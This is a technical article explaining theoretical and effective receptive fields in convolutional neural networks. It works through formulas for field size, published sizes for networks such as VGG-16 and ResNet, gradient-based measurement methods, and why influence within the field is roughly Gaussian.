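# Theoretical and effective receptive fields in deep convolutional networks

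## The theoretical receptive field and how to compute it

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a prediction through a series of layers. Each layer computes every value in its output from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer's output, so a value inside the network can depend only on a bounded region of the image, called its receptive field.

Researchers use "receptive field" in two senses. The theoretical receptive field (TRF) depends only on the architecture and has a sharp boundary. The effective receptive field (ERF) is the part of the TRF whose pixels have a non-negligible influence, and it has to be measured on an actual network. The TRF is easier to find because anyone can calculate it by hand from a list of layers.

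### What a convolutional layer computes

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels with three channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of kernels, each a small block of weights, typically with a 3×3 grid for each input channel. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the kernel as sliding across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds the products to get one output value. It uses the same weights at every position. Each kernel produces one output channel, so a layer with 64 kernels has 64 output channels. A unit is one value in a layer's output, at one position in one channel. After the sum, the network usually applies a fixed non-linear function to each unit separately, most often the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

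The stride is the number of positions the kernel moves between adjacent outputs. With stride 2, the output grid is about half as wide and half as high as the input. A pooling layer also slides a window over its input, but it has no weights and outputs the largest or average value in the window. Dilation puts gaps between a kernel's weights, so nine weights can span a 5×5 area. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers, unchanged, to the block's output.

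Padding is a border of zeros added around a layer's input. Without it, the kernel can't be centered on pixels at the edges, so the output is smaller than the input. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5×5 kernels reduce a 240×240 pixel image to 200×200, a loss of about 30% of its area.

The term "receptive field" comes from neuroscience. Charles Sherrington used it in 1906 for the area of a dog's skin from which he could elicit a scratch reflex, and in 1938 Haldan Hartline applied it to single neurons in the frog's retina. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, credit David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel with popularizing it. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that early visual areas detect local features and later ones combine them. Terminology in deep learning is inconsistent. Le and Borji use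 "effective receptive field" for the TRF, the whole region of the image that can influence a unit, as do Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. An "effective receptive field" size in an older paper may therefore have been calculated by summing over kernel sizes rather than measured.

### From kernel sizes to a field size

The TRF of a unit is the input region outside which no pixel can change the unit's value. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016) describes a unit's receptive field as the image locations to which it is "path-connected". A path here is a chain of kernel weights that links a pixel to the unit through the layers, so a pixel with no path to the unit cannot affect it.

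The horizontal and vertical axes do not interact, so one row of pixels is enough for the derivation. Suppose that each unit in some layer has a field of r pixels. Neighbouring positions in that layer lie a certain distance apart when measured on the image, and this distance, the jump, equals the product of all the strides so far. Now add a layer with kernel size k. Each new unit combines k neighbouring positions. One of them already accounts for r pixels, and each of the other k − 1 extends the field by one jump. Starting from a single pixel and repeating the step for every layer gives

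$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\, j_l, \qquad j_l = s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1},$$

where $k_l$ and $s_l$ are the kernel size and stride of layer $l$, and $j_l$ is the jump at its input.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the same sum by working backward from one unit in the last layer and counting the positions it covers in each earlier layer. If the unit covers r positions in one layer, a kernel of size 1 with stride s spreads them over sr − (s − 1) positions in the layer below, and a kernel of size k adds k − 1 more. This gives the recurrence $r_{l-1} = s_l r_l + (k_l - s_l)$, and solving it down to the image yields the formula. Padding doesn't appear in the formula because it shifts the field without changing its size.

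Three 3×3 layers with stride 1 have a field of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels, the same as one 7×7 layer. Simonyan and Zisserman built their networks on this equivalence. If every layer has C input and C output channels, the three small layers need 27C² weights instead of 49C², and they apply three non-linearities instead of one.

VGG-16 is convenient for showing the full calculation because it has no branches. It has thirteen 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, grouped into five stages that each end in a 2×2 pooling layer with stride 2. The entries below are calculated from these layers.

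| Stage | Convolutions | Jump | Pixels added by convolutions | Pixels added by pooling | TRF after the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 48 | 8 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 96 | 16 | 212 |

A 3×3 kernel adds 2 pixels in the first stage and 32 in the fifth and last stage, which accounts for more than half of the total. Araujo and colleagues also list a receptive field of 212 pixels for this network. *Learning to segment with image-level supervision* (2017) gives 196, which is the receptive field at the last convolution, before the final pooling layer adds 16 pixels.

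Shelhamer and colleagues published a third figure, 404 pixels, which includes the fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16. Every output of a fully connected layer depends on every input, so they treat the layer as a convolution whose kernel covers its entire input. The first such layer in VGG-16 has a 7×7 kernel at a jump of 32 and adds 6 × 32 = 192 pixels to the receptive field, which is why a field size is hard to interpret without knowing which layer it describes.

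### Dilated layers and branching networks

A kernel of size k with dilation d spans d(k − 1) + 1 positions, and replacing k with this span is the only change the formula needs. A 3×3 kernel counts as size 5 with dilation 2 and size 9 with dilation 4, but it still has nine weights per input channel.

Networks with skip connections or parallel branches have many paths from the image to a unit, each with its own receptive field. The usual rule is to keep the largest. *Size Matters* (2021) justifies this on the grounds that the receptive field should contain everything that could influence the unit, so a smaller field inside it adds nothing. The rule assumes that all paths shrink the grid by the same factor. Araujo and colleagues add that the fields must share a centre, and they construct a network for which the rule fails. One branch has a single 5-wide kernel with stride 2, the other has two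 3-wide kernels with stride 1, and the network adds their outputs. The second output unit depends on six input samples and the third on five, so the layer has no single receptive field size.

If the routes have the same stride but different centres, a fixed window still exists, though it can be larger than any single route's receptive field. Vedaldi and Lenc (2014), in *MatConvNet Convolutional Neural Networks for MATLAB*, compute it by taking the leftmost and rightmost edges across all the routes' fields.

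The route with the largest receptive field can be unrepresentative of the others, so *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) records both the smallest and largest fields over all routes to a layer. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network of blocks with skip connections, a signal that bypasses every block passes through only the opening 7×7 convolution and 3×3 pooling layer, both with stride 2, so its field is 7 + (3 − 1) × 2 = 11 pixels. The longest route has a field of 427 pixels in the version from torchvision, a widely used library of vision models, according to *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021).

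### The sizes of well-known networks

Araujo and colleagues ran their algorithm on twelve standard classifiers from a TensorFlow library. The table below lists eight of them. The last column, calculated from the receptive field sizes, compares each field with an image 224 pixels wide, the input size Simonyan and Zisserman used to train VGG-16.

| Network | Year of the model | TRF in pixels | TRF ÷ 224 |
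|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2014 | 195 | 0.9 |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 212 | 0.9 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 315 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 483 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 1027 | 4.6 |
| Inception v3 | 2015 | 1311 | 5.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 1507 | 6.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 2016 | 3039 | 13.6 |

Ten of the twelve fields exceed 224 pixels. These sizes are calculated from each network's layer list, so they do not go out of date as measurements can, but they can differ between implementations. Kim and colleagues give 427, 971 and 1451 pixels for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 in torchvision, and attribute the difference from the TensorFlow values to implementation details. The difference is 56 pixels for all three networks. This would happen if three 3×3 convolutions each came just before a halving of the grid in one version and just after it in the other. In the first version they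 would have jumps of 4, 8 and 16 instead of 8, 16 and 32, and would add 8 + 16 + 32 = 56 fewer pixels.

A deeper network can have a smaller TRF. In torchvision, ResNet-34 has a TRF of 899 pixels, more than twice that of the deeper ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues attribute this to early strides in ResNet-34's blocks, but the number of 3×3 convolutions explains more of the difference. Both networks have 16 blocks, with two 3×3 convolutions per block in ResNet-34 and only one in ResNet-50, where the other two convolutions in each block are 1×1 and don't enlarge the field.

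Araujo and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the TRF across their networks, and they conjectured that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy. Two years later, Kim and colleagues compared nine ResNet variants and found no such trend. A widened ResNet-50 with a 427-pixel field classified 78.5% of images correctly, compared with 78.3% for ResNet-152, which has a 1451-pixel field. Among networks whose fields already exceed the image, a larger field seems to improve accuracy little by itself.

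### What the field guarantees

If two images agree on every pixel inside a unit's TRF, the unit has exactly the same value on both. This holds for any weights, trained or untrained, and however much the images differ outside the TRF. The unit depends only on the few positions under its kernel, each of those depends only on the few under its own kernel, and so on back to the image, so no pixel outside the TRF can affect the unit's value. This is also true with max pooling, because the image affects which value in the window passes through but not which positions the window covers.

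A pixel inside the TRF does not necessarily affect the output. A path from the pixel to the output shows that the pixel could matter under some setting of the weights, but the actual weights may be zero, two paths may cancel, or a ReLU may block the signal for a given image. The TRF can even contain pixels with no path to the output. For example, a layer with kernel size 1 and stride 3 uses every third position and skips the two in between, but the formula counts the skipped positions because it gives the distance between the outermost connected pixels. ResNets have similar layers on their skip connections, which use 1×1 convolutions with stride 2. The parallel route through a 3×3 kernel uses the skipped positions, so Kim and colleagues describe the affected pixels as only partially dead.

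The guarantee also holds only if each layer has a fixed window. Vedaldi and Lenc point to networks such as Fast R-CNN, an object detector, which crop their inputs at data-dependent locations. The connections in these networks are set only when an image is processed, so the architecture alone does not determine them.

### Operations that make the field global

Several common components have fixed connections that span the whole grid. One of them, batch normalization, behaves differently in training and in use. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced it to stabilise training by rescaling each channel to mean 0 and variance 1. During training, a convolutional layer's mean and variance are computed over all positions of all the images in the current mini-batch, the small set of images that the network processes together in one training step, so each unit depends on every pixel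 of its own image. Araujo and colleagues therefore give the field during training as the whole image. If anything, this is too small, because the unit also depends on the other images in the mini-batch.

The link is weak for any single position. Write $\hat{x}_i$ for the normalised value at one position, $m$ for the number of values that share the mean, and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation. Differentiating Ioffe and Szegedy's formula, without its small stabilising constant, gives

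$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1 + \hat{x}_i \hat{x}_j}{m\,\sigma} \qquad (i \neq j).$$

With 32 images and a 14×14 grid, m is 32 × 14 × 14 = 6,272, so a typical distant position has several thousand times less influence than the unit's own, though the effects of a change across the whole picture can still add up. Once training ends, the network replaces the batch statistics with fixed averages from the training data. Batch normalisation then multiplies each unit by a constant and adds another, which counts as a kernel of size 1, so the TRF returns to the value in the formula. Testing for zero influence outside the TRF therefore requires switching the network out of training mode first.

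A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over all positions, feeds the averages through a small fully connected network, and multiplies each channel by the factor the network outputs for it. The averages are computed from the input image during both training and inference, so every unit after the block has the whole image as its TRF. Within the block, however, a distant pixel can affect a unit only by changing the factor that scales its entire channel equally at every position.

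Instance normalisation and group normalisation also make the field global during both training and inference, because they compute a mean and variance over positions within each image. Ioffe and Szegedy mention earlier schemes that normalise across channels at a single location. These leave the TRF unchanged because they do not average over positions.

In a network with any of these global components, the formula still gives the size of the input region that the kernels cover, but a unit may also depend on input outside that region.

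### Units near the border

The formula gives the same field size for every unit in a layer, including units so close to the edge that part of their field lies outside the image. Padding fills that part with zeros, which are the same for every image, so a border unit depends on fewer real pixels than a central one.

In VGG-16, most units in the last pooling layer have receptive fields that extend past the edge of a 224-pixel image. For an image of this size, the layer is a 7×7 grid. By the formulas of Araujo and colleagues, the field of the unit at position u, counting from 0, begins at pixel 32u − 90 and is 212 pixels wide. The top-left unit's field therefore runs from pixel −90 to pixel 121 in each dimension, so only 122 of its 212 columns, and about a third of its area, lie inside the image. Only the central unit's field, which runs from pixel 6 to pixel 217, lies entirely inside the image.

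Zero padding differs from placing the image on a black background because the network adds fresh zeros at every convolution, whereas a real black border would pass through the kernels and come out of the first layer as nonzero values. Simonyan and Zisserman noticed a practical consequence when they compared two ways of testing their networks. On a cropped image, zeros surround the feature map at each layer. When the network runs over the full image, neighbouring parts of the image take the place of those zeros, so each unit draws on more context. For the same reason, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2014), in *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs*, give two field sizes for VGG-16, 224 pixels with zero padding and 404 pixels when it runs over a larger image.

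In deeper networks, every unit's field extends past the edge of the image. The TensorFlow ResNet-50 has a TRF of 483 pixels. From that size and the padding Araujo and colleagues list, one can calculate that even the corner units of the final 7×7 grid have an entire 224-pixel image within their fields. All 49 units therefore cover the same real pixels, and any difference between them must lie in how influence is spread inside the field. Araujo and colleagues remark that pixels near the centre carry more weight because they have more paths to the unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines how much more.

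## The effective receptive field and how it is measured

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li, Urtasun and Zemel define the ERF of a unit as the region containing every input pixel with a non-negligible impact on that unit. They measure impact with the input gradient, the partial derivative of the unit's value with respect to the pixel. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.2, a small increase in the pixel raises the unit's value by a fifth of that amount. The gradient covers only small changes, so it may not accurately predict the effect of replacing the pixel outright.

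The definition sets no threshold below which an impact counts as negligible. In a network with ReLUs, the gradient also changes from one image to the next. Every published ERF therefore depends on a rule for combining gradients over images and a rule for where the field ends, and research groups have chosen different rules.

### From one unit back to the image

Backpropagation is the algorithm that finds how a network's error depends on its weights during training. It starts with the derivative of the error with respect to each output and works back one layer at a time by the chain rule. Luo and colleagues keep the algorithm but change its starting point:

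1. Run the network on an image and choose the unit at the centre of the output grid.
2. Set the gradient to 1 at that unit and to 0 at every other output.
3. Propagate these values back through the layers to the image, which gives one gradient for each pixel.
4. Repeat with other images and average the resulting maps.

Measuring the effective receptive field requires no labels or loss function. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image, whereas changing the pixels one at a time would take a separate forward pass for each. Researchers usually measure the central unit because padding cuts off part of the receptive field of units near the border.

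For one row of pixels and one channel, the backward step through a layer is

$$g_{p-1}(i) = \phi'_p(i) \sum_a w_a\, g_p(i+a),$$

where $g_p$ is the gradient at layer $p$, the $w_a$ are the kernel weights, and $\phi'_p(i)$ is the slope of the non-linearity at position $i$. For a ReLU the slope is 1 if the value there is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is how the image enters the calculation.

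In a one-dimensional network with three layers, 3-wide kernels, all weights equal to 1 and no non-linearity, the gradient starts as a single 1 at the unit. It becomes 1, 1, 1 one layer back, then 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and finally 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 at the image. Each number in this last row counts the paths from that pixel to the unit. In two dimensions, each entry is the product of a row value and a column value, so the central pixel has a gradient of 7 × 7 = 49 and each corner has a gradient of 1. All 49 pixels of the 7×7 TRF affect the unit, but each corner has only about 2% of the central pixel's influence.

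### Channels and signs

A unit is one channel at one position, but many published maps combine all the channels at that position. Kim and colleagues average the channels at the central position before taking the gradient. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sum the channels instead in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, which introduced RepLKNet, a convolutional network with kernels up to 31 pixels wide, and compared its ERF with those of ResNets. An average and a sum differ only by a constant factor, so they give the same relative map on a linear scale.

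Combining channels can still change the map, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A pixel that raises one channel and lowers another by the same amount disappears from the combined map even though it affects both units. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. If their gradients at some pixel had independent random signs, averaging would shrink them by a factor of about √2048, or 45, while a gradient common to every channel would keep its full size. A channel-averaged map therefore emphasises influence that the channels share, and its shape may not match the ERF of any individual unit.

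The same cancellation can occur between images. Suppose one pixel has gradients of +3 and −3 on two photographs and another has +1 on both. The ways of averaging then rank the two pixels differently:

| Gradients on the two images | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Mean after setting negatives to zero | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 and −3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 9 |
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

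Only the signed mean ranks the second pixel higher. To prevent this cancellation, Kim and colleagues rectify the gradients, which means setting negative ones to zero. They rectify each image's map before averaging and recommend processing one image at a time, because gradients of opposite sign would already have cancelled in an average. The order also matters for colour. Kim and colleagues average the red, green and blue gradients before rectifying, so a positive red gradient and an equally negative green one can cancel. Ding and colleagues rectify each colour separately before adding them, which preserves the red gradient.

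Squaring the gradients before averaging is the natural choice for an untrained network. Luo and colleagues show that if the weights are random with mean zero, the expected gradient is zero at every pixel, so a signed average over many networks tends towards a blank map. The variance of the gradient does not vanish, and in their analysis it has an approximately Gaussian shape. They do not specify in their main text whether they averaged signed, absolute or squared gradients to produce their experimental maps.

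The choice of statistic affects the measured width of the field. If the variance falls off as exp(−r²/2σ²) with distance r from the centre, its square root falls off as exp(−r²/4σ²), which is a Gaussian with standard deviation √2 σ. A plot of root-mean-square gradients is therefore 41% wider than a plot of variances from the same network, and the region above any fixed fraction of the peak has twice the area. Mean absolute gradients also have the wider profile, provided that the distribution of gradients differs only in scale from pixel to pixel. So do rectified gradients if positive and negative values are equally likely, because rectifying then halves the mean absolute value everywhere.

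In a trained network, the mean gradient can be nonzero. The mean square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the two maps can also differ in shape.

### Noise, photographs and image size

Luo and colleagues note that in networks with ReLUs, the central output unit is often exactly zero. No gradient then passes back, so a map from a single image can be blank. They fed random inputs to their test networks and averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds. For 20-layer networks with random weights, averaging over 100 runs, each with new weights and inputs, gave fields that looked much more Gaussian. Some of the irregularity in a published map may therefore come from too few runs.

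Random inputs suit a test of the theory, but a trained network responds to the structure of real images. In *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution*, for example, Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to predict how the crystal grains in a metal grow, using data from phase-field simulations, a standard method in materials science. The gradient maps were nearly identical for all output points inside a grain. At the boundary between two grains, the field was narrow and elongated along the boundary, and where several grains met, it was broader and more dispersed. Averaging over all output points would hide these differences, and the width of the averaged field would depend on how many points of each kind were included.

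Measurements by Kim and colleagues from 2021 suggest how much the width of the effective receptive field can shift for photographs. They first measured networks trained on ImageNet, using bird pictures from the CUB-200-2011 dataset. They then trained the same networks further on Caltech-101, a set of everyday object categories, and measured them again on its test images. The horizontal sigma of ResNet-34 fell from 96 to 78 pixels and that of ResNet-50 from 65 to 57, while that of a widened ResNet-101 rose from 57 to 60. Both the weights and the photographs changed between the two measurements, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Still, the second digit of a sigma measured on one dataset is unreliable as an estimate for another.

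Image size also limits what can be measured. Kim and colleagues used 224×224 inputs, which are smaller than the TRFs of all nine networks they tested. If a round Gaussian is centred in an image of this size, 88% of it lies inside when sigma is 60 pixels, but only 57% when sigma is 96 pixels. Fitting a curve can account for the missing tails if the true shape is close to Gaussian. Counting pixels or calculating a share of the total cannot, because these methods include only the influence inside the image.

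Ding and colleagues reduced this problem by resizing 50 ImageNet photographs to 1024×1024, which leaves more room for the field. Resizing also spreads each edge and texture over more pixels than in the 224×224 training images. This may change the activations that determine which ReLUs pass a gradient.

### Linear and logarithmic maps

Gradients fall off so steeply that a map drawn on a linear scale often looks like a bright spot on a black background, whereas a logarithmic scale makes the outer pixels visible. *WovenAnchor Matcher* (2026), on a network that finds matching points in two images, displays gradient magnitudes on a common colour range from −6 to 0, so its maps show only relative influence. In powers of ten, −6 is a millionth of the peak, a level that a Gaussian reaches 5.3 sigma from its centre. Treating the whole coloured area as the ERF would therefore overestimate its size.

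In the RepLKNet paper the logarithm also affects the reported numbers. Ding and colleagues add up the rectified gradients at each pixel over all images and colours, call the result S, and compute

$$A = \log_{10}(S + 1).$$

They then divide A by its largest value so that every map runs from 0 to 1, and calculate their size measure from the scaled values.

Adding 1 inside the logarithm makes the result depend on the absolute size of the gradients, even after dividing by the maximum. If S is 1 at the centre and 0.01 at a pixel with 1% of the central pixel's influence, that pixel's scaled value is 0.014, close to its true share. If S is 1,000 at the centre and 10 at the pixel, the scaled value is 0.35. Adding more photographs raises S everywhere, so the field looks wider even though the network has not changed. The choice between summing and averaging channels matters for the same reason, although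 it makes no difference on a linear scale.

For a round Gaussian, half of the influence lies within 1.18 sigma of the centre. After the logarithmic transformation with a peak of 1,000, half of the total lies within 2.09 sigma, an area about three times as large. With a peak of a million, the area is about six times the original. Ding and colleagues reported a larger difference between their networks. The region holding half of the scaled total covered 43.2% of the image for RepLKNet-31 and 3.2% for ResNet-101, a factor of 13.5. The logarithm makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to have produced the gap between the networks by itself.

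### Measures of size

Researchers reduce a map to a single number in several ways, two of which Luo and colleagues use. In their derivation, the ERF size is one standard deviation of the Gaussian, which they describe as roughly the radius. In their experiments, they count the pixels whose value exceeds 4.55% of the value at the centre and take the square root of the count, which gives the side of a square with the same area. Here, "ERF size" means the second measure unless stated otherwise. In the 7×7 example above, the threshold is 0.0455 × 49 ≈ 2.2, which excludes only the four corners, so the ERF size is √45 ≈ 6.7 pixels.

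Kim and colleagues fit a two-dimensional Gaussian to the map and report its standard deviation along each axis, along with R², the proportion of the map's variation that the fit accounts for. In their first set of measurements, R² ranged from 0.79 for ResNet-34 to 0.95 for a widened ResNet-50. Part of the misfit comes from a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels inside the field, which a smooth curve cannot match. The checkerboard can also affect thresholds. If the central pixel is a weak one, with half the influence of its strong neighbours, a threshold at 4.55% of its value includes strong pixels out to 2.75 sigma instead of 2.49. A threshold relative to the map's maximum avoids this problem but is more sensitive to a single noisy pixel.

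Lan and colleagues count the n pixels whose gradient exceeds 1% of the maximum and report the diameter of a circle with the same area, √(4n/π). The ERF of their grain growth model had an average diameter of 12.3 pixels and covered 9.7% of the area of the TRF, which was 35 pixels wide. Measuring the width as √n instead would give 10.9 pixels for the same ERF.

Ding and colleagues find the smallest central rectangle that holds a chosen share t of the total and report its area as a fraction of the image. For ResNet-101 and t = 20%, this was a square of 103×103 pixels, about 1% of the image. Lan and colleagues' 9.7% is a fraction of the TRF, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The measure also has an upper limit. If every pixel contributed equally, a rectangle holding 99% of the total would cover 99% of the image. RepLKNet-31 reached 98.6% for t = 99%, so a network with a wider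 field could score only slightly higher.

Another option is to calculate the spread directly. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) does this for the receptive fields of learned filters by taking the spatial variance along each axis, which is the average squared distance from the centre in that direction, weighted by the filter's absolute values. This requires no fit, and for a round Gaussian the variance along each axis is σ². However, squaring the distance gives faint, remote pixels a large weight. Suppose that 95% of the influence forms a Gaussian with a σ of 20 pixels and the other 5% is spread evenly over a 224×224 image. The σ calculated from the variance rises to 24 pixels, while the ERF size grows by only about 1%, because the background is far below the threshold.

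### Conversions for a round Gaussian

If the field is a round Gaussian, simple arithmetic converts one measure into another. The influence at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), and a thin ring at that distance has an area proportional to r. The share of influence beyond a radius R is therefore

$$\frac{\int_R^\infty r\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}\,dr}{\int_0^\infty r\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}\,dr} = e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

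The right-hand side is also the height of the Gaussian at R relative to its peak. So in two dimensions, the region where the Gaussian exceeds a fraction q of its peak always contains a fraction 1 − q of the influence. A threshold of 4.55% of the peak encloses 95.45% of the influence, and a threshold of 1% encloses 99%.

Setting the height to 0.0455 gives R = σ√(2 ln(1/0.0455)) = 2.49σ. The disc has an area of 19.4σ², so the ERF size, which is the square root of the area, is 4.41σ. Luo and colleagues describe this threshold as two standard deviations, because 95.45% of a one-dimensional Gaussian lies within 2σ of its mean. However, the threshold does not correspond to a disc of radius 2σ, which holds only 1 − e⁻² = 86.5% of the influence. The square root of that disc's area is 3.54σ, a fifth less than the size the threshold gives.

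The Gaussian's integral over a square is the product of one integral per axis, so a central square with side 2a holds [erf(a/(σ√2))]² of the total, where erf is the error function. Solving for a gives the last three rows of the table, which apply to maps on a linear scale, before any logarithm.

| Measure | Used by | Size for a round Gaussian | Share of influence inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a fitted Gaussian | Kim and colleagues | 1.00σ | 39.3% within this radius |
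| Square root of the number of pixels above 4.55% of the centre | Luo and colleagues | 4.41σ | 95.45% |
| Diameter of a circle with the area above 1% of the maximum | Lan and colleagues | 6.07σ | 99% |
| Side of the central square for t = 20% | Ding and colleagues | 1.19σ | 20% |
| Side of the central square for t = 50% | Ding and colleagues | 2.10σ | 50% |
| Side of the central square for t = 99% | Ding and colleagues | 5.61σ | 99% |

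The same field can thus have a published size of 1 sigma or 6 sigma. Lan and colleagues' diameter of 12.3 pixels corresponds to a sigma of 2.0 and an ERF size of 8.9 pixels, if their field is close to a round Gaussian. This conversion is approximate because the fields at grain boundaries are elongated. It is also less exact for small fields, where the pixels are large compared with sigma. The 7×7 example has a sigma of √2, for which the table gives an ERF size of 6.2 pixels, while the direct count gives 6.7.

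Converting the size measure does not remove the effects of the other choices. For example, two groups measured the last layer of ResNet-101. Kim and colleagues found a sigma of 60 pixels in 2021. The areas that Ding and colleagues tabulated a year later for t = 20%, 50% and 99% correspond to squares 97, 183 and 485 pixels wide. Dividing these widths by the factors in the table gives sigmas of 82, 87 and 86 pixels, which agree fairly well with each other but are about 40% larger than Kim and colleagues' figure. The logarithm would account for some of the difference. The two groups also used different photographs, image sizes and ways of combining colours, and they may have used different trained weights. Neither paper varies these choices one at a time, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 40% comes from each.

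Two published ERF sizes are comparable only if both measurements treat channels, signs, images and scaling in the same way, and use either the same size measure or measures with a known conversion between them. Some papers still use "effective receptive field" in its older sense, to mean the TRF, as *IDSD* (2026) does in describing a method for separating mixed signals.

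## Why influence is roughly Gaussian, and what the argument assumes

When a network has no non-linearity and all its weights equal 1, the input gradient at a pixel is the number of paths from that pixel to the unit, so counting these paths gives the shape of the field. Luo and colleagues first derive the shape for kernels with equal weights, then extend the result to unequal and random weights.

### Counting paths

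With one row of pixels and kernels two weights wide, a path traced back from the unit moves at each layer to either the left or the right position under the kernel. After n layers, its distance from the left edge of the TRF is the number of right-hand moves it has made. The number of paths to pixel t, counting from 0, is therefore the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$, the number of ways to choose the t layers where the path moves right. Four layers give 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to the five pixels. As n grows, these numbers approach a Gaussian curve.

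With k weights there are k possible moves at each layer, and the number of paths to pixel t is the coefficient of $x^t$ in

$$(1 + x + x^2 + \dots + x^{k-1})^n .$$

Multiplying out the brackets means picking one power of x, and so one move, from each layer. The coefficient of $x^t$ counts the choices whose moves add up to t. Three layers of 3-wide kernels give the row 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 from the earlier example. Luo and colleagues derive the same expression through the Fourier transform, which turns n repeated convolutions into an nth power.

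### From path counts to a random walk

Unequal weights need a different argument. Suppose that the weights are non-negative, and divide them by their sum so that they add up to 1. This rescales the whole gradient map without changing its shape. The weights can now serve as probabilities for a random walk that starts at the unit and, at each layer, moves by m positions with probability w(m). The probability of any one route is the product of the weights along it, which is also what that path contributes to the gradient. Adding up all the routes that end at pixel t gives

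$$g(t) = P(S_n = t), \qquad S_n = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_n,$$

where $X_l$ is the move at layer l. The normalised gradient at a pixel equals the probability that the walk ends there.

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps with the same distribution is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of a single step, as long as its variance is finite. The mean of the sum is n times the mean of one step, and its variance is n times the variance of one step. For k equal weights, a step is equally likely to be any of 0, 1, …, k − 1. Its mean square is (k − 1)(2k − 1)/6 and its squared mean is (k − 1)²/4. The difference between the two is (k² − 1)/12, so

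$$\sigma^2 = \frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}.$$

Each layer with a 3-wide kernel adds 2/3 to the variance. After 20 such layers, sigma is 3.65 pixels and the TRF is 41 pixels wide. The gap widens with depth because sigma grows only as the square root of the number of layers, while the TRF grows linearly.

A lopsided kernel can have a nonzero mean, which shifts the centre of the field at each layer. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the shift is a third of a pixel per layer, so after 20 layers the field is centred almost 7 pixels from the middle of the TRF.

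### Two dimensions and random weights

If all the weights in a k×k kernel are equal, the horizontal and vertical moves are independent, and the number of paths to a pixel is its row count times its column count. The product of the two Gaussians is

$$e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\, e^{-y^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre. The influence is therefore round even though the TRF is square. Other non-negative kernels lead to a Gaussian with elliptical contours, stretched in the direction in which the kernel itself is more spread out.

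A network's initial weights are random and about half are negative, so they can't be treated as probabilities. Luo and colleagues assume that the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance C, and work with the variance of the gradient, which here equals its mean square.

Path counting shows why the variance is Gaussian. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over paths, and each path contributes the product of its n weights. Squaring the sum gives a squared product for each path and a cross term for each pair of different paths. Two different paths to the same pixel use different weights in at least one layer. Those two weights are independent and have mean zero, so the cross term averages to zero. Each squared product averages $C^n$, which leaves

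$$\mathbb{E}[g(t)^2] = C^n N(t),$$

where N(t) is the number of paths to pixel t. The variance therefore has the same shape that the gradient itself has when all weights are 1, with the same sigma. Luo and colleagues obtain this one layer at a time, by convolving the map of variances with a kernel of ones. The result describes an average over many random networks, and the map of any single network can look quite different.

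### Negative weights

The random-walk argument assumes non-negative weights, but trained kernels have weights of both signs. A NeurIPS reviewer of Luo and colleagues' paper asked why it considered only positive weights and how much this limited the analysis. The published version leaves a proof for negative weights to future work but reports that the conclusions held "reasonably well" in experiments with them.

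Changing the sign of one weight can remove the Gaussian shape. With the kernel (1, 1, −1) in place of (1, 1, 1), three layers give gradients of 1, 3, 0, −5, 0, 3, −1. The two pixels next to the centre still have six paths each, but three of the products are positive and three are negative, so the gradient is zero. Some other kernels with mixed signs preserve the shape in magnitude. With the edge-detecting kernel (−1, 2, −1), all the paths to a given pixel have the same sign, and three layers give −1, 6, −15, 20, −15, 6, −1, whose magnitudes are binomial coefficients.

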